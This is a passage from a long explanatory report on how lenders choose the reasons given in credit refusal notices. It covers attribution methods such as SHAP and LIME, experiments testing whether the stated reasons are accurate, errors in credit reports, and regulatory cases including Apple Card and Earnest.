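| Enquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
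| Total | 9.5 | 13.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and enquiries, but correcting either of the omitted factors would help the applicant more than correcting either of the listed ones. If the applicant was 3.5 units over the threshold, paying down the cards would have brought approval, while clearing up the late payments or the enquiries alone would not. If the credit bureau had reported the utilisation wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

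An alternative is to rank factors by how much the score changes when each one improves on its own. This counts the joint effect twice, which is why the last column adds up to 13.5 when the real gap is 9.5. Shanklin and colleagues also show that such a ranking can fail badly. Suppose the model adds a penalty of 4 if either of two factors is bad, and both are bad. Improving one leaves the whole penalty in place, so both factors get zero, even though together they may be the largest cause of the refusal.

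Shapley attribution gives 2 to each factor in this case as well, so an applicant who needs to fix only one of two problems gets the same numbers as an applicant who must fix both. No rule based on those numbers alone could distinguish the two applicants.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the Shapley ranking is right only if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of responsibility for the gap. The regulation requires neither that reading nor ranking by individual effects.

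### Competing definitions of faithfulness

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did with a given input. Researchers have defined it in several incompatible ways, so a lender cannot simply measure and maximise it. Shanklin and colleagues examined eight definitions. Some require the numbers in an attribution to match the changes in the score when inputs change. Others require the score to move when the named factors change. A third kind requires the score to stay roughly the same when the named factors keep their values and all the others change.

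They prove that these definitions can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their example is a model with four inputs and a score of 20. Removing each input on its own lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1, and one explanation gives exactly these numbers, so it matches single changes perfectly. But the two inputs it ranks highest produce a score of only 1 by themselves, while the top pairs in two other explanations produce 7 and 6. It also comes last when explanations are judged by how far the score falls after their top two inputs are removed. The model is not strange, since adding an input never lowers its score.

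In the credit example with the joint effect of 4, the top two factors also depend on the test used. An intervention test changes only the feature named in an explanation and checks whether the score moves as described. If the lender tests each factor separately, short history and high utilisation have the largest effects. If it instead looks for the pair that lowers the log-odds most when both improve, the result is late payments with either short history or high utilisation, because fixing one of the interacting factors removes the whole joint effect.

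| Test | Best pair of reasons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Improve each factor separately | Short history and high utilisation | Log-odds fall by 4 for each |
| Improve both named factors together | Late payments and high utilisation (or short history) | Log-odds fall by 7 |
| Improve everything except the named factors | Late payments and enquiries | Log-odds stay 5.5 above the reference |

Shanklin and colleagues argue that better measurement can't resolve this kind of disagreement, because the definitions test different claims. A list of two factors might mean that the refusal depended on them or that they were enough to cause it. Someone has to choose between these meanings before judging whether the list is faithful, and Shanklin and colleagues think the choice should depend on the purpose of the explanation. For credit notices, the purposes can conflict. A notice meant to help applicants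 correct errors should list factors with large individual effects, but one meant to deter discrimination has to show what the decision was based on, even if the applicant can do nothing about it.

### From a reason to something an applicant can do

Barocas and colleagues compare principal reasons with counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have reversed the decision, such as earning $5,000 more. The EU Court of Justice suggested this type of explanation in Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A counterfactual is more precise than a principal reason, but it can hide serious problems because it gives the easiest route to approval. For example, it might cite a small change in income when the decision rested largely on something the applicant cannot change.

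"The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons" identifies four assumptions behind the belief that either kind of explanation will be useful. The first is that a change in an input corresponds to a clear action. An applicant told to increase their income might take a better-paid job, but that would reset their length of employment, which the model may also count. Waiting for a raise would improve both income and length of employment. The notice may not mention length of employment, so the applicant could follow its advice and still be denied credit.

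The second assumption is that a lender can compare different inputs using only the spread of values in its data. One lender might equate a year in a job with $5,000 of income and another with $10,000, and neither figure reflects how hard the changes would be for a particular applicant. This is a serious problem for any method that looks for the nearest passing profile, since "nearest" depends on the scale. It seems less serious for the commentary's methods and for Shapley attribution, which compare inputs in a common unit, either points or log-odds. However, that unit measures effects on the score, not the effort an applicant would need to make.

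Third, an explanation can leave out the rest of a person's life. Someone who needs better health insurance may be right to change jobs, even if staying would help their credit application.

The fourth assumption is that the model stays the same, that raising an input always moves the score in the same direction, and that the lender decides only whether to lend. But lenders retrain their models, so an applicant who spends a year making the suggested changes may be scored by a different one. The effect of an input may also reverse. For example, a model might give higher scores to people with two to four years in a job than to those with five or more. And a lender usually chooses an interest rate too, so the changes needed to get a loan at a high rate may differ from those needed to get a low one.

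Some of these problems have partial remedies. Nair and colleagues constrained their model so that six of its ten inputs could affect risk in only one direction, and they argue that lenders should do this wherever they expect such a relationship. They also object to models whose scores jump at a cut-off, because two almost identical applicants can fall on opposite sides of it and receive scores so different that comparing their records won't explain the gap. The same objection applies to traditional scorecards, which divide each characteristic into ranges.

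Barocas and colleagues are more concerned that the lender makes these choices. A lender that must select a few factors out of many can select the ones that suit it. For example, it could explain how to qualify for the interest rate that earns it the most. Checking the mathematics would not reveal this, because the explanation could be entirely accurate.

### Why a duty to be accurate does not fix the list

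A lender that must describe its decision accurately cannot cite factors that the model ignores. In the scorecard example, a lender that has chosen the near-pass comparison also cannot cite length of history, because the applicant scored above average on it. When one factor dominates under every reasonable comparison, most methods will put it first. The choice of comparison and method matters most when several factors have effects of similar size or act together, and both are more likely in a model with many overlapping inputs.

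In those cases, a refusal can have several defensible lists of reasons. Two lenders using the same model can give the same person different reasons for a refusal without either making a mistake. To check a notice, an examiner therefore needs to know the reference profile, the grouping of inputs and the rule for joint effects. A regulator could prescribe these choices, or it could leave them to lenders but require each lender to record its choices in advance and apply them to every applicant. The second option would at least stop a lender from picking the most convenient list for each case.

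## Experiments on whether credit explanations are accurate and useful

Several lists of reasons can be defensible for the same refusal, so it matters how the explanation tools available to lenders behave in practice. Researchers can test these tools without involving borrowers. They train a lending model on real credit records, use a tool to explain its refusals, and then alter the records to see whether the factors the tool named affected the model's decisions.

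### Testing commercial and open-source tools

FinRegLab, a US nonprofit research organisation, ran the main public test of these tools with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford's business school. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) used credit bureau records of more than 600,000 people who applied for a credit card in 2011 or 2012. They trained four models to predict whether an applicant would go bankrupt or default on a card within two years. Two fairly simple models, a logistic regression (which adds up weighted inputs) and a small neural network, used 44 inputs each. Two complex models, a larger neural network and a collection of decision trees built with XGBoost, used 652 inputs each.

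The researchers treated anyone with a predicted risk above 10% as refused. They drew 3,000 refused applicants and asked each tool for the four main factors behind each refusal. Five companies supplied answers, and the researchers added four open-source tools. All nine used either SHAP or LIME. SHAP is a software package that estimates Shapley values. LIME fits a simple linear model to the lending model's behaviour near the applicant and takes the reasons from the linear model.

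Nobody knew the true reasons for the refusals, so the researchers judged the tools indirectly. In a neighbour test, they looked for another applicant who closely resembled the refused one on the four features the tool had named. If those features explained the refusal, the model should have refused the neighbour too. In an intervention test, they changed the four features, in the applicant's favour where possible, and checked whether the model would then approve the applicant. For comparison, they repeated both tests with four features picked at random.

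| Source of the four reasons | Complex models: neighbours approved | Complex models: approved after the change | Logistic regression: neighbours approved | Logistic regression: approved after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, ranked by how much each feature raised the risk | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Random features | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

On complex models, this version of SHAP was clearly the best, while LIME was only slightly better than picking features at random. The commercial tools did no better or worse overall than the open-source ones.

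SHAP's results depended heavily on the setting for ranking features. Some versions ranked them by the size of their effect in either direction, so a feature that had strongly helped the applicant could appear among the reasons for the refusal. With these versions, the complex models approved up to 24% of neighbours, compared with at most 6% for the versions that counted only harmful effects. A lender could easily choose the wrong setting without realising it, because the resulting notices would look normal.

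On the logistic regression, SHAP did better in the neighbour test and LIME did better in the intervention test. Shanklin and colleagues proved that tests of faithfulness can rank explanations in opposite orders, and this is an example with real credit records.

The neighbour test is also easier to pass for the wrong reason. People with many overdue accounts usually have other problems on file, so a model will refuse most of them whichever features it relies on. To check for this, the researchers compared the effect of changing the named features with the effect of changing the features most closely correlated with them. On complex models, the named features had the larger effect for every SHAP tool that counted only harmful effects, but for LIME they did so in only 56% of cases.

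Even the best tool's four reasons accounted for a small part of a complex model's decision. Changing the inputs they named got only 15% of refused applicants approved. Many of the 3,000 applicants were far above the threshold for refusal, and the decision of a model with 652 inputs depends on so many of them that no four have much effect.

### How often attribution methods agree

Blattner and colleagues counted how many of the four reasons given to a refused applicant would match if two lenders used the same model but bought their explanation tools from different companies. Two of the better SHAP tools agreed on an average of 2.4 reasons for the logistic regression and 1.8 for the complex models. Two LIME tools agreed on 1.1 and 0.3, respectively.

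Some of these differences are trivial. One tool might list mortgage payments 30 days late and another might list those 60 days late, but a notice would probably describe both as late mortgage payments. The researchers therefore sorted the features into 14 categories and counted the matching reasons again. For the better SHAP tools on complex models, agreement rose from 1.8 reasons to 2.25.

Blattner and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement between the better tools disappears after grouping or after allowing for correlated features. Their figures for grouping support this only weakly, since almost two of the four reasons still differed. The correlations give stronger support. Features that two of these tools listed in the same position had an average correlation of 45 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 17 for random pairs.

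Changing the model altered the listed reasons more than changing the explanation tool did. The two complex models were about equally accurate, but the lists that the same SHAP method produced for them shared 30% of their features. The difference is not necessarily a mistake, because a notice must describe the model that made the decision. But a person refused by two banks could receive two largely different lists and not know which to act on.

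Later work on other data also found that attribution methods disagree. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared how SHAP and LIME ranked the features of a credit risk model by overall importance. They shared eight of their top ten features but put them in different orders. LIME ranked owning a home first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. The correlation between the two orders was 0.43, which is too low to rule out chance with only eight features. Agreement on the top ten is not much help to a lender that gives four reasons, because it needs the order to be right.

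*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) used credit card data from Taiwan to compare SHAP rankings across models. The strongest and weakest predictors kept similar ranks, but the ranks of some others varied widely. Both studies ranked features for a whole model rather than for one person. If the pattern also holds for individual refusals, the first reason in a notice is probably more reliable than the third or fourth.

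### Accurate reasons that offer no recourse

A tool can name the right factors without giving an applicant a workable way to get approved. Blattner and colleagues asked companies to propose changes that could realistically get each of the 3,000 refused applicants approved within a year. For the logistic regression, the companies' tools proposed an average of eight changes per person, which worked for 80% of applicants. For the XGBoost model, they proposed an average of 62, which worked for 36%. One tool succeeded for 98% of applicants on the XGBoost model, but it proposed an average of 235 changes per person. Another tool, which kept to four changes, succeeded for 7%.

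Many of the proposals were also unrealistic. For both models, about a quarter of the changes were larger than any the researchers had seen people make in a year. The routes to approval also had little in common with the reasons for refusal. For the XGBoost model, the two lists of features typically had one feature in common, and for 37% of applicants they had none.

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, propose a direct measure of whether a reason could help. The responsiveness of a feature is the chance that changing it, and nothing else, reverses the decision:

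responsiveness of feature j = (reachable records that the model approves) / (all reachable records)

A reachable record is one the applicant could get by changing feature j and anything that necessarily changes with it. For example, nobody can lengthen their account history without also getting older.

In an example from the paper, a model refuses a 24-year-old applicant with three loans and no guarantor. It would approve the same person with two loans or none but, oddly, not with one. Two of the three possible reductions work, so the number of loans has a responsiveness of 2/3. Adding a guarantor always works, so it scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it. The measure counts every possible change equally, even though paying off one loan may be much easier than paying off three, so a score of 2/3 doesn't mean that a real person has a two in three chance of approval.

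Cheon and colleagues tested lists of up to four reasons on three public datasets: 5,842 home-equity credit records from the scoring company FICO, 1,000 German loan records, and 120,268 records from the Give Me Some Credit competition. With logistic regression on the FICO data, 77% of the lists from the explanation method SHAP and 93% of those from another method, LIME, contained no feature that could reverse the decision by itself.

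These figures include applicants for whom no method could have found a single helpful feature. In the FICO example, 22% of refused applicants could do nothing to get approved, and another 37% would have had to change two or more features together. A fairer test of SHAP is how often it found a single helpful feature when one existed, which can be calculated from the published figures.

| Data and model | Refused applicants whom a single change could help | Refused applicants for whom SHAP named such a change | SHAP's success rate where a single change could help |
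|---|---|---|---|
| FICO, logistic regression | 41.0% | 22.7% | 55% |
| FICO, XGBoost | 25.3% | 17.7% | 70% |
| German, logistic regression | 74.2% | 0.0% | 0% |
| German, XGBoost | 68.2% | 0.9% | 1% |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 72.4% | 53.2% | 73% |
| Give Me Some Credit, XGBoost | 76.0% | 56.7% | 75% |

SHAP did reasonably well on two of the datasets and failed almost completely on the German one. Applicants could change only 9 of the 36 features in the German dataset, and SHAP mostly chose from the other 27. When Cheon and colleagues restricted it to changeable features, it named a helpful one for 35% of the applicants whom the logistic regression refused. That was a big improvement, but a single change could have helped more than twice as many.

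SHAP's explanations may still have been accurate in these cases. SHAP measures how much each feature contributed to the score, and a large contribution may come from something that nobody can change. Even when a feature can be changed, changing it may not be enough for approval. Late payments may be the largest reason for a refusal, but clearing them up won't bring approval for someone who also needs to pay down their card balances.

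Applicants who know which feature to change may still not know how far or in which direction to change it. Cheon and colleagues found an applicant using 99% of their available credit whom the model would have approved at 66%, rejected at 55%, and approved again at anything below about 50%. Another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, could get approved only by earning at least 581 less, which few people would guess from a notice that said "monthly income".

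Cheon and colleagues suggest listing only responsive features. For people who cannot change the outcome, they suggest giving no explanation and alerting the developer or a regulator instead. This would be illegal in the US, because every refused applicant has a right to the principal reasons. A lender could still use responsiveness scores to add advice to a notice. The scores might be even more useful to regulators, for finding models that leave many people with no way to get approved. The figures are best-case estimates, since they exclude only changes that are impossible for anyone, such as getting younger.

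### Explanations from a lender with something to hide

The tests so far have assumed that the lender wants to give the right reasons. Bordt and colleagues argued in 2022 that explanations produced after the fact fail when the explainer's interests oppose the recipient's. The lender chooses the method, settings and reference profile, and the applicant cannot check the resulting list of reasons against the model. A lender can give innocent-looking reasons for a decision made on improper grounds.

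*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that useful explanations of single decisions cannot exist for arbitrarily complex models, even if the explainer is honest and computes everything perfectly. Roughly, if a model could do anything with a slightly different applicant, we can't learn anything about the next decision from an explanation of this one. Real lending models are not that erratic, and Blattner and colleagues did get information about them from the better SHAP tools. The proof is still a good argument for limiting how complicated a lending model can be.

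A conflict of interest may be hard to see from the explanations themselves. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts assessed sample explanations of a bank's automated decisions against the GDPR. They found the explanations hard to understand, incomplete and of little use to someone trying to exercise their rights. But they did not think the explanations created a conflict of interest between the bank and its customers. Perhaps there was none in these samples, or perhaps selective explanations are hard to distinguish from others.

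### Whether interpretable models cost accuracy

The main defence of the duty to give reasons is that it influences which models lenders choose, before they send any notices. A lender that must explain every refusal has an incentive to use a model that is interpretable by construction, meaning people can see how it works without a separate explanation tool. If such models are nearly as accurate as complex ones, the duty could do a lot of good with little downside, even if the notices are flawed.

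There is some evidence of this incentive, but it comes from banks' reports rather than controlled tests. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which draws on discussions with banks, says banks adopted machine learning more slowly for credit decisions than for uses such as fraud detection. Regulation was part of the reason, and the need to produce adverse action notices can affect when and how a bank adopts these models. But a bank can also keep a complex model and add an explanation tool such as SHAP, so the duty to produce notices encourages interpretable models without requiring them.

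Researchers usually measure the accuracy of credit models by AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repaid. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Older results suggested that simple models had a serious disadvantage. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods in which ensembles, which combine many models, gained 0.03 to 0.05 in AUC. Blattner and colleagues found a similar gap between logistic regression (0.820) and XGBoost (0.871), but their logistic regression used only 44 inputs and XGBoost used 652, so the gap doesn't show how much accuracy an interpretable method loses.

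Newer interpretable models seem to do better. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) tested one, the explainable boosting machine, on loans from the US platform Lending Club. It learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results, much like a scorecard with smooth curves instead of ranges. The researchers trained their models on loans made up to July 2015 and tested them on loans from roughly the next three years.

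The explainable boosting machine had an AUC of 0.674, compared with 0.669 for XGBoost and 0.665 for logistic regression. It did almost as well with only 10 inputs as with all of them. Letting it use combinations of inputs improved another accuracy measure by at most 0.4%. One combination produced a strange pattern in which people with high incomes and small loans looked more likely to default than people with low incomes and large loans.

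Schwartz and colleagues did not try hard to optimise XGBoost, and the three models were so close that their order may mean little. One interpretable method, which adds simple decision rules to a logistic regression, was less accurate than XGBoost. Still, the result is encouraging because an additive model has no joint effects to divide among the reasons, although the lender must choose a reference profile.

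A less drastic option is to keep the complex model but let some inputs affect risk in only one direction, as Nair and colleagues recommend. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) measured how much this lowers AUC on five public datasets with three software libraries. The average relative loss was 0.1% on Lending Club, 0.2% on Give Me Some Credit, 0.3% on the German data and 1.1% on Taiwanese credit cards.

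The loss was 2.4% on the fifth dataset, which covered bankruptcies of Polish companies. Koklev constrained 41 of its 64 inputs, a larger share than in any other dataset. The constraints also increased the average squared error of the predicted probabilities by 12.9%, which matters to a lender that sets interest rates by predicted risk. The loss looks small in consumer lending, but the two datasets with the smallest losses had ten inputs or fewer, and a bank that uses hundreds of inputs might lose more.

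One-way constraints would have prevented the case in which an applicant had to earn less to get approved. But they don't make the model readable, because it may still contain hundreds of decision trees and its inputs can still interact.

Interpretability also doesn't guarantee recourse. In tests by Cheon and colleagues, logistic regression left 22% of refused applicants in the FICO dataset with no route to approval, while XGBoost left 53%. But in the Give Me Some Credit dataset, logistic regression left 16%, XGBoost 12% and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, 0.2%. A lender that wants refused applicants to have a way to qualify needs to test separately whether they do.

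### What these tests cannot show about real applicants

None of these experiments tested the letters that people receive. The credit bureau that supplied the data to Blattner and colleagues required them to hide some feature names, so they could not translate the tools' outputs into the broader phrases that lenders use in notices. A lender could still turn an accurate list of features into a vague or misleading letter.

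Editing one entry in a credit record is also different from changing one's finances. A real applicant might pay off a card with a personal loan, which would cancel part of the benefit. Blattner and colleagues point out that the test can also understate the benefit, because paying down a balance may improve several other features that the test held fixed.

The experiments that involve people mostly ask for opinions. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), participants rated different kinds of explanation for several imagined decisions. For a refused loan, they preferred explanations that compared the refusal with an approval or described what would have led to one, such as a higher income. This suggests that people would like more than a list of factors, but it does not show that they would understand the advice or be able to follow it. Nobody in the study had a real loan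 at stake. Researchers have to follow real applicants after a refusal to learn whether notices lead them to correct errors, improve their finances or apply again.

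## What reason notices have done for borrowers and regulators

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. There is fairly good evidence on how often credit reports contain errors, and some on what regulators find when they inspect lenders. It is much harder to tell whether people who receive a notice go on to correct an error or improve their credit.

### How often credit reports are wrong

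The best evidence on errors in credit reports comes from a 2012 study by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency. Mithal, an FTC official, described it to a Senate subcommittee. The researchers selected people at random, and 1,001 took part. Each participant worked with a trained study associate to check their reports from the three national credit bureaus for errors that could affect their credit. The researchers encouraged participants who found errors to dispute them. They then pulled the reports again, counted any change as confirmation of the error, and obtained a new credit score.

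| Result | People | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed a possible material error | 262 | 26% |
| Got at least one report changed | 206 | 21% |
| Had a different credit score afterwards | 129 | 13% |
| Moved into a lower-risk credit tier | about 50 | 5% |

Most participants who disputed something gained little. According to the FTC, about one participant in 20 saw a score change by more than 25 points, and one in 250 saw a change of more than 100 points. Still, if the 5% figure holds for the roughly 200 million Americans with credit files, about 10 million people were probably paying more for credit because of a mistake.

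The true figures could be lower, because a bureau may change a disputed entry without agreeing that it was wrong, for example when the lender has sent a newer balance. They could also be higher, because the study didn't count errors that participants overlooked or that the bureaus refused to correct.

Later surveys found more errors, but they relied on volunteers, who may be more likely to take part if they already suspect a problem. Consumer Reports' *Almost Half of Participants in Credit Checkup Study Find Errors* (2024) covers more than 4,000 people. Of those who managed to check their reports, 44% found an error, and more than a quarter found a serious one. In an earlier Consumer Reports survey of 5,858 volunteers, just over a third reported errors. According to the National Association of Realtors, the credit bureaus' trade association called that survey false and misleading and claimed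 that 98% of credit profiles were accurate.

The association's claim may conflict less with the FTC study than it seems to. The FTC counts a person as affected if one of their three reports is bad, even if the other two are fine. How much the two conflict also depends heavily on which errors the association counts.

### Whether notices lead people to correct errors

In the FTC study, study associates, not notices, prompted the corrections by sitting down with people and going through their credit reports. Outside such studies, most people who see their reports do so through a monitoring service or the free annual report, and relatively few request one after being refused credit.

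Notices could still plausibly help borrowers find errors in their credit reports. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must tell them they can get a free copy and dispute any errors. The stated reasons can then show them what to look for. The FTC's *Report to Congress Under Sections 318 and 319* (2004) gives the example of an applicant who reads "too many finance company loans" and knows they have none.

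Many errors would be harder to spot. Wrong balances and wrongly recorded late payments were among the main types in the 2012 study. Someone with several cards who reads that their balances are too high may believe it, and someone who has paid late once may not suspect that their file shows three late payments.

The applicant may also see a different file from the one the lender used. In an example from the FTC, Jane A. Smith applies for a loan, and the lender gives the credit bureau incomplete details about her. The bureau might send the lender Jane B. Smith's file, or both files. When Jane A. asks for her own report, the bureau requires more identification from her than it did from the lender, so it will probably find the right file. She then sees a clean report with no sign of the mix-up. The reasons in her notice may be the only evidence that the lender looked at someone else's debts.

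Congress had asked the FTC to consider giving refused applicants the same report the lender saw. The FTC recommended against it in 2004, mainly because of the cost. One bureau estimated that its database would have to grow from 210 million files to 5 billion records. The problem also seemed uncommon, because only one of the three bureaus ever sent lenders more than one file for an applicant, and it said it did so for fewer than 1% of requests. But the FTC could not establish how often lenders refused people because of the wrong file.

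An applicant who does find an error still has to get it corrected, and this may have become harder. ProPublica (2026) analysed complaints to the CFPB about credit bureaus. TransUnion's rate of resolving them in the customer's favour began to fall sharply in the summer of 2025, and by October it was roughly half what it had been. Experian's rate also fell sharply. A change in the kinds of complaints could explain part of this, particularly as there were so many. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026) counts 5 million people who complained about the three bureaus in 2025. Its brief still relies on the FTC's 2012 study for the rate of errors in credit reports.

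### Whether borrowers understand notices and learn from them

Surveys of financial knowledge only partly address this question. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, surveyed 1,578 people about credit reports, credit scores and the dispute process. A survey like the GAO's can show whether people know what a credit score is, but not whether a refused applicant understands the reason "number of accounts" or acts on it.

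Complaints about the Apple Card, a credit card Goldman Sachs issued with Apple, show some of what borrowers misunderstand. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes complaints from people unhappy with the bank's decisions. Almost all of them thought their credit scores should have earned them approval or better terms, but they had very different ideas of what their scores were based on. Many also wrongly believed that spouses who share their finances are entitled to equal credit terms. These were mostly people with good access to credit who cared enough to write to a regulator, so the average refused applicant probably doesn't understand credit scoring much better.

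In June 2020, Apple and Goldman Sachs went further than a notice by introducing Path to Apple Card, which gives some declined applicants steps to follow, such as reducing card debt and clearing overdue balances. Those who complete the steps get the card. By March 2021, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and the bank had approved nearly 5,000, although many had not yet had time to finish.

These numbers don't show how much the instructions helped. People often apply for credit when their finances are unusually bad, and some would have recovered anyway. The program also differs from a notice because it names actions and the bank commits to the result.

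A randomised experiment would give a much better answer. A lender could send some refused applicants its usual notice and others a clearer one, then use credit bureau records to compare how many in each group paid down debts, disputed errors or later obtained credit. It could also ask both groups what they thought the reasons meant. The law entitles every refused applicant to reasons, so the experiment could not include a group that received none. Without such an experiment, the claim that notices educate borrowers is mostly an assumption.

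### What regulators found about how lenders choose reasons

The evidence on enforcement is more concrete. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) reported on examinations of car lenders that used machine-learning scores, some with more than a thousand inputs. These lenders had not done enough to ensure that their notices complied with the law, and in particular had not checked whether their methods for selecting reasons produced accurate results.

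The CFPB does not report how many notices were wrong, or whether any were. It uses the plural "institutions" even when a finding may concern only one, so readers can't tell how common the problem is. But given how much one software setting mattered in the tests by Blattner and colleagues, a lender that has never tested its method has little reason to trust its notices.

Examiners told the lenders to test and validate their methods. The lenders updated their policies and sent in reports on their efforts, which the CFPB was still reviewing when it published the findings.

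A Massachusetts case gives a closer view of how reasons can go wrong. On July 10, 2025, the state Attorney General's Office announced a settlement with Earnest, a company that makes and refinances student loans (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The settlement document, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, details the allegations, which Earnest denies and no court has ruled on.

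Earnest employees who turned down an application by hand chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times, the menu left out educational factors that Earnest's models used, such as the type of degree, the school's rank and its former students' average loan default rate. If the real reason was missing, the employee picked another one. Earnest also had a model that generated reasons automatically. When it failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the scoring model had refused the applicant, without any insight into how the scoring model had reached that decision.

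This is much the same mistake as ticking the closest item on the CFPB's sample form, which Regulation B does not allow. It has little to do with the difficulty of dividing a score among its inputs, because even a perfect attribution would have been useless if the list of reasons had no entry for the factor it identified.

The settlement requires Earnest to have methods for ensuring that it uses interpretable models and for checking that each reason on every notice is accurate. This goes further than the CFPB's instruction to validate the method that produces the reasons, since a method that is right on average can still be wrong about a particular person. But the settlement does not define an accurate reason, and Shanklin and colleagues have shown that reasonable definitions can conflict.

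### The Apple Card investigation

Apple launched its card in August 2019. That November, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, even though they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses generally own property in common. A customer service agent could not explain the difference. One of Apple's co-founders then described a similar gap between his terms and his wife's. Goldman Sachs reviewed both couples' files and within days raised the women's limits to match their husbands'.

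The women had no legal right to an explanation. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services, lenders must explain a denial to the applicant, but not the amount or terms of the credit they grant. The bank also made new cardholders wait six months before asking for a higher limit, a rule it dropped after the complaints.

The department investigated. It reviewed several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and asked the bank to explain its decision in each of their cases. The bank explained every decision, citing factors such as income, existing debt, credit utilisation and missed payments. These factors were lawful, and the decisions appeared to follow the bank's credit policy. Spouses who thought of their finances as shared often had quite different credit records. In some couples, only one spouse was named on the mortgage. In others, one spouse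 had several cards and a credit line while the other had a single card.

The bank could have prevented much confusion by giving these explanations at the start. But they couldn't show whether the bank treated women worse than men. To test that accusation, the department examined data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, covering the period from the card's launch to the first complaints. It used regression analysis to compare outcomes for men and women while allowing for other differences between them. Men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and the department found no evidence of intentional discrimination or unlawful disparate impact.

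This is fairly strong evidence against the accusation as people made it on Twitter, but the department did not publish its estimates or list the characteristics it controlled for. The choice of characteristics can change the result. If a wife has a thinner credit record because only her husband's name is on the mortgage, the resulting difference will look legitimate in a regression that controls for credit history. The department acknowledged that lawful credit scoring can still reflect and perpetuate inequality.

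### Why individual reasons cannot show a pattern across groups

An example shows why the department needed data on so many applicants. Suppose two lenders each receive applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women and approve 80% of the men and 60% of the women.

| Approved applicants | Lender A: men | Lender A: women | Lender B: men | Lender B: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long credit history | 720 of 800 | 360 of 400 | 475 of 500 | 375 of 500 |
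| Short credit history | 80 of 200 | 240 of 600 | 325 of 500 | 225 of 500 |
| Total | 800 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | 800 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 |

Lender A approves 90% of people with long histories and 40% of people with short ones, whether they are men or women. Its overall gap between men and women arises because a larger share of the women have short histories. At Lender B, men and women have the same mix of histories, but women's approval rate is 20 percentage points lower for both long and short histories. Something other than length of history accounts for that gap, and a regulator would want to know what it is.

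Either lender could send a woman with a short credit history the same notice, citing length of credit history, and it could be accurate in both cases. She could not tell from the notice which kind of lender she had dealt with. Even every notice the lenders sent would not be enough, because the comparison also requires the records of people they approved.

Lender A may still be at fault, because a model that relied less on length of credit history might predict repayment just as well. Until July 2026, federal regulators could use Regulation B's effects test to investigate that possibility.

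In examinations of credit card companies that the CFPB reported in January 2025, examiners ran statistical analyses and found worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants than for white ones, in both approvals and pricing. They then used open-source tools to build alternatives to the lenders' scoring models. For most of the models they reviewed, they found an alternative that appeared to reduce the disparities meaningfully while predicting about as well. Reason notices could not have revealed these alternatives, because a notice describes only the model the lender used.

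Reasons can still help an investigator decide where to look. Massachusetts alleges that Earnest's use of school default rates penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. If refused applicants had seen "default rate at your school" in their notices, a journalist or a civil rights group might well have asked who attended the schools with high rates, though they would still have needed data on many applicants to find out.

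### What the duty achieves when few people read the notices

The duty to give reasons is defensible even if most recipients throw the notice away. It forces a lender to record why it refused each applicant. It also gives regulators a rule they can enforce without proving that the lender discriminated, because a false reason is itself a violation.

In the Earnest case, the attorney general's office treated the inaccurate notices as a breach of ECOA, and therefore of the state's consumer protection law, separately from its allegations about race and immigration status. CFPB examiners also relied on the accuracy requirement when they told car-loan companies to test their methods. Using the requirement for enforcement has become more valuable now that the federal effects test is gone.

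The argument about records is weaker. If Earnest's employees did substitute one reason for another, the stored reasons would have misled an investigator as well as the applicant. The settlement therefore requires Earnest to keep, besides the reasons, data on each application's inputs, the model's prediction, how Earnest used that prediction, and whether it approved the loan and at what price. For loans it made, it must also keep the repayment history. With these data, an investigator could check the stated reasons and compare groups of applicants. A law could require lenders to keep such records without requiring them to send letters.

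However, a reason notice reaches someone who knows facts the lender may not, such as whether they ever had a finance company loan. Even if only one recipient in a hundred objects, the lender and its regulator may learn of an error they would not have found in the lender's data.

The legal duty also needs a regulator willing to enforce it. The CFPB published its examiners' findings in January 2025, and four months later it withdrew the circulars the examiners had cited. In July, the state of Massachusetts made a lender promise to check the reasons it gives.

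## How banks validate credit models, and what validation has missed

A lender can give accurate reasons for a refusal and still be using a bad model. Banks look for bad models through independent testing, called model validation. From 2011 to 2026, US banks based this work on a document known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. Its methods are better at finding errors that are present when a bank builds a model than errors that develop later because lenders and borrowers adapt to the model's scores.

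### What the 2011 guidance asked of banks

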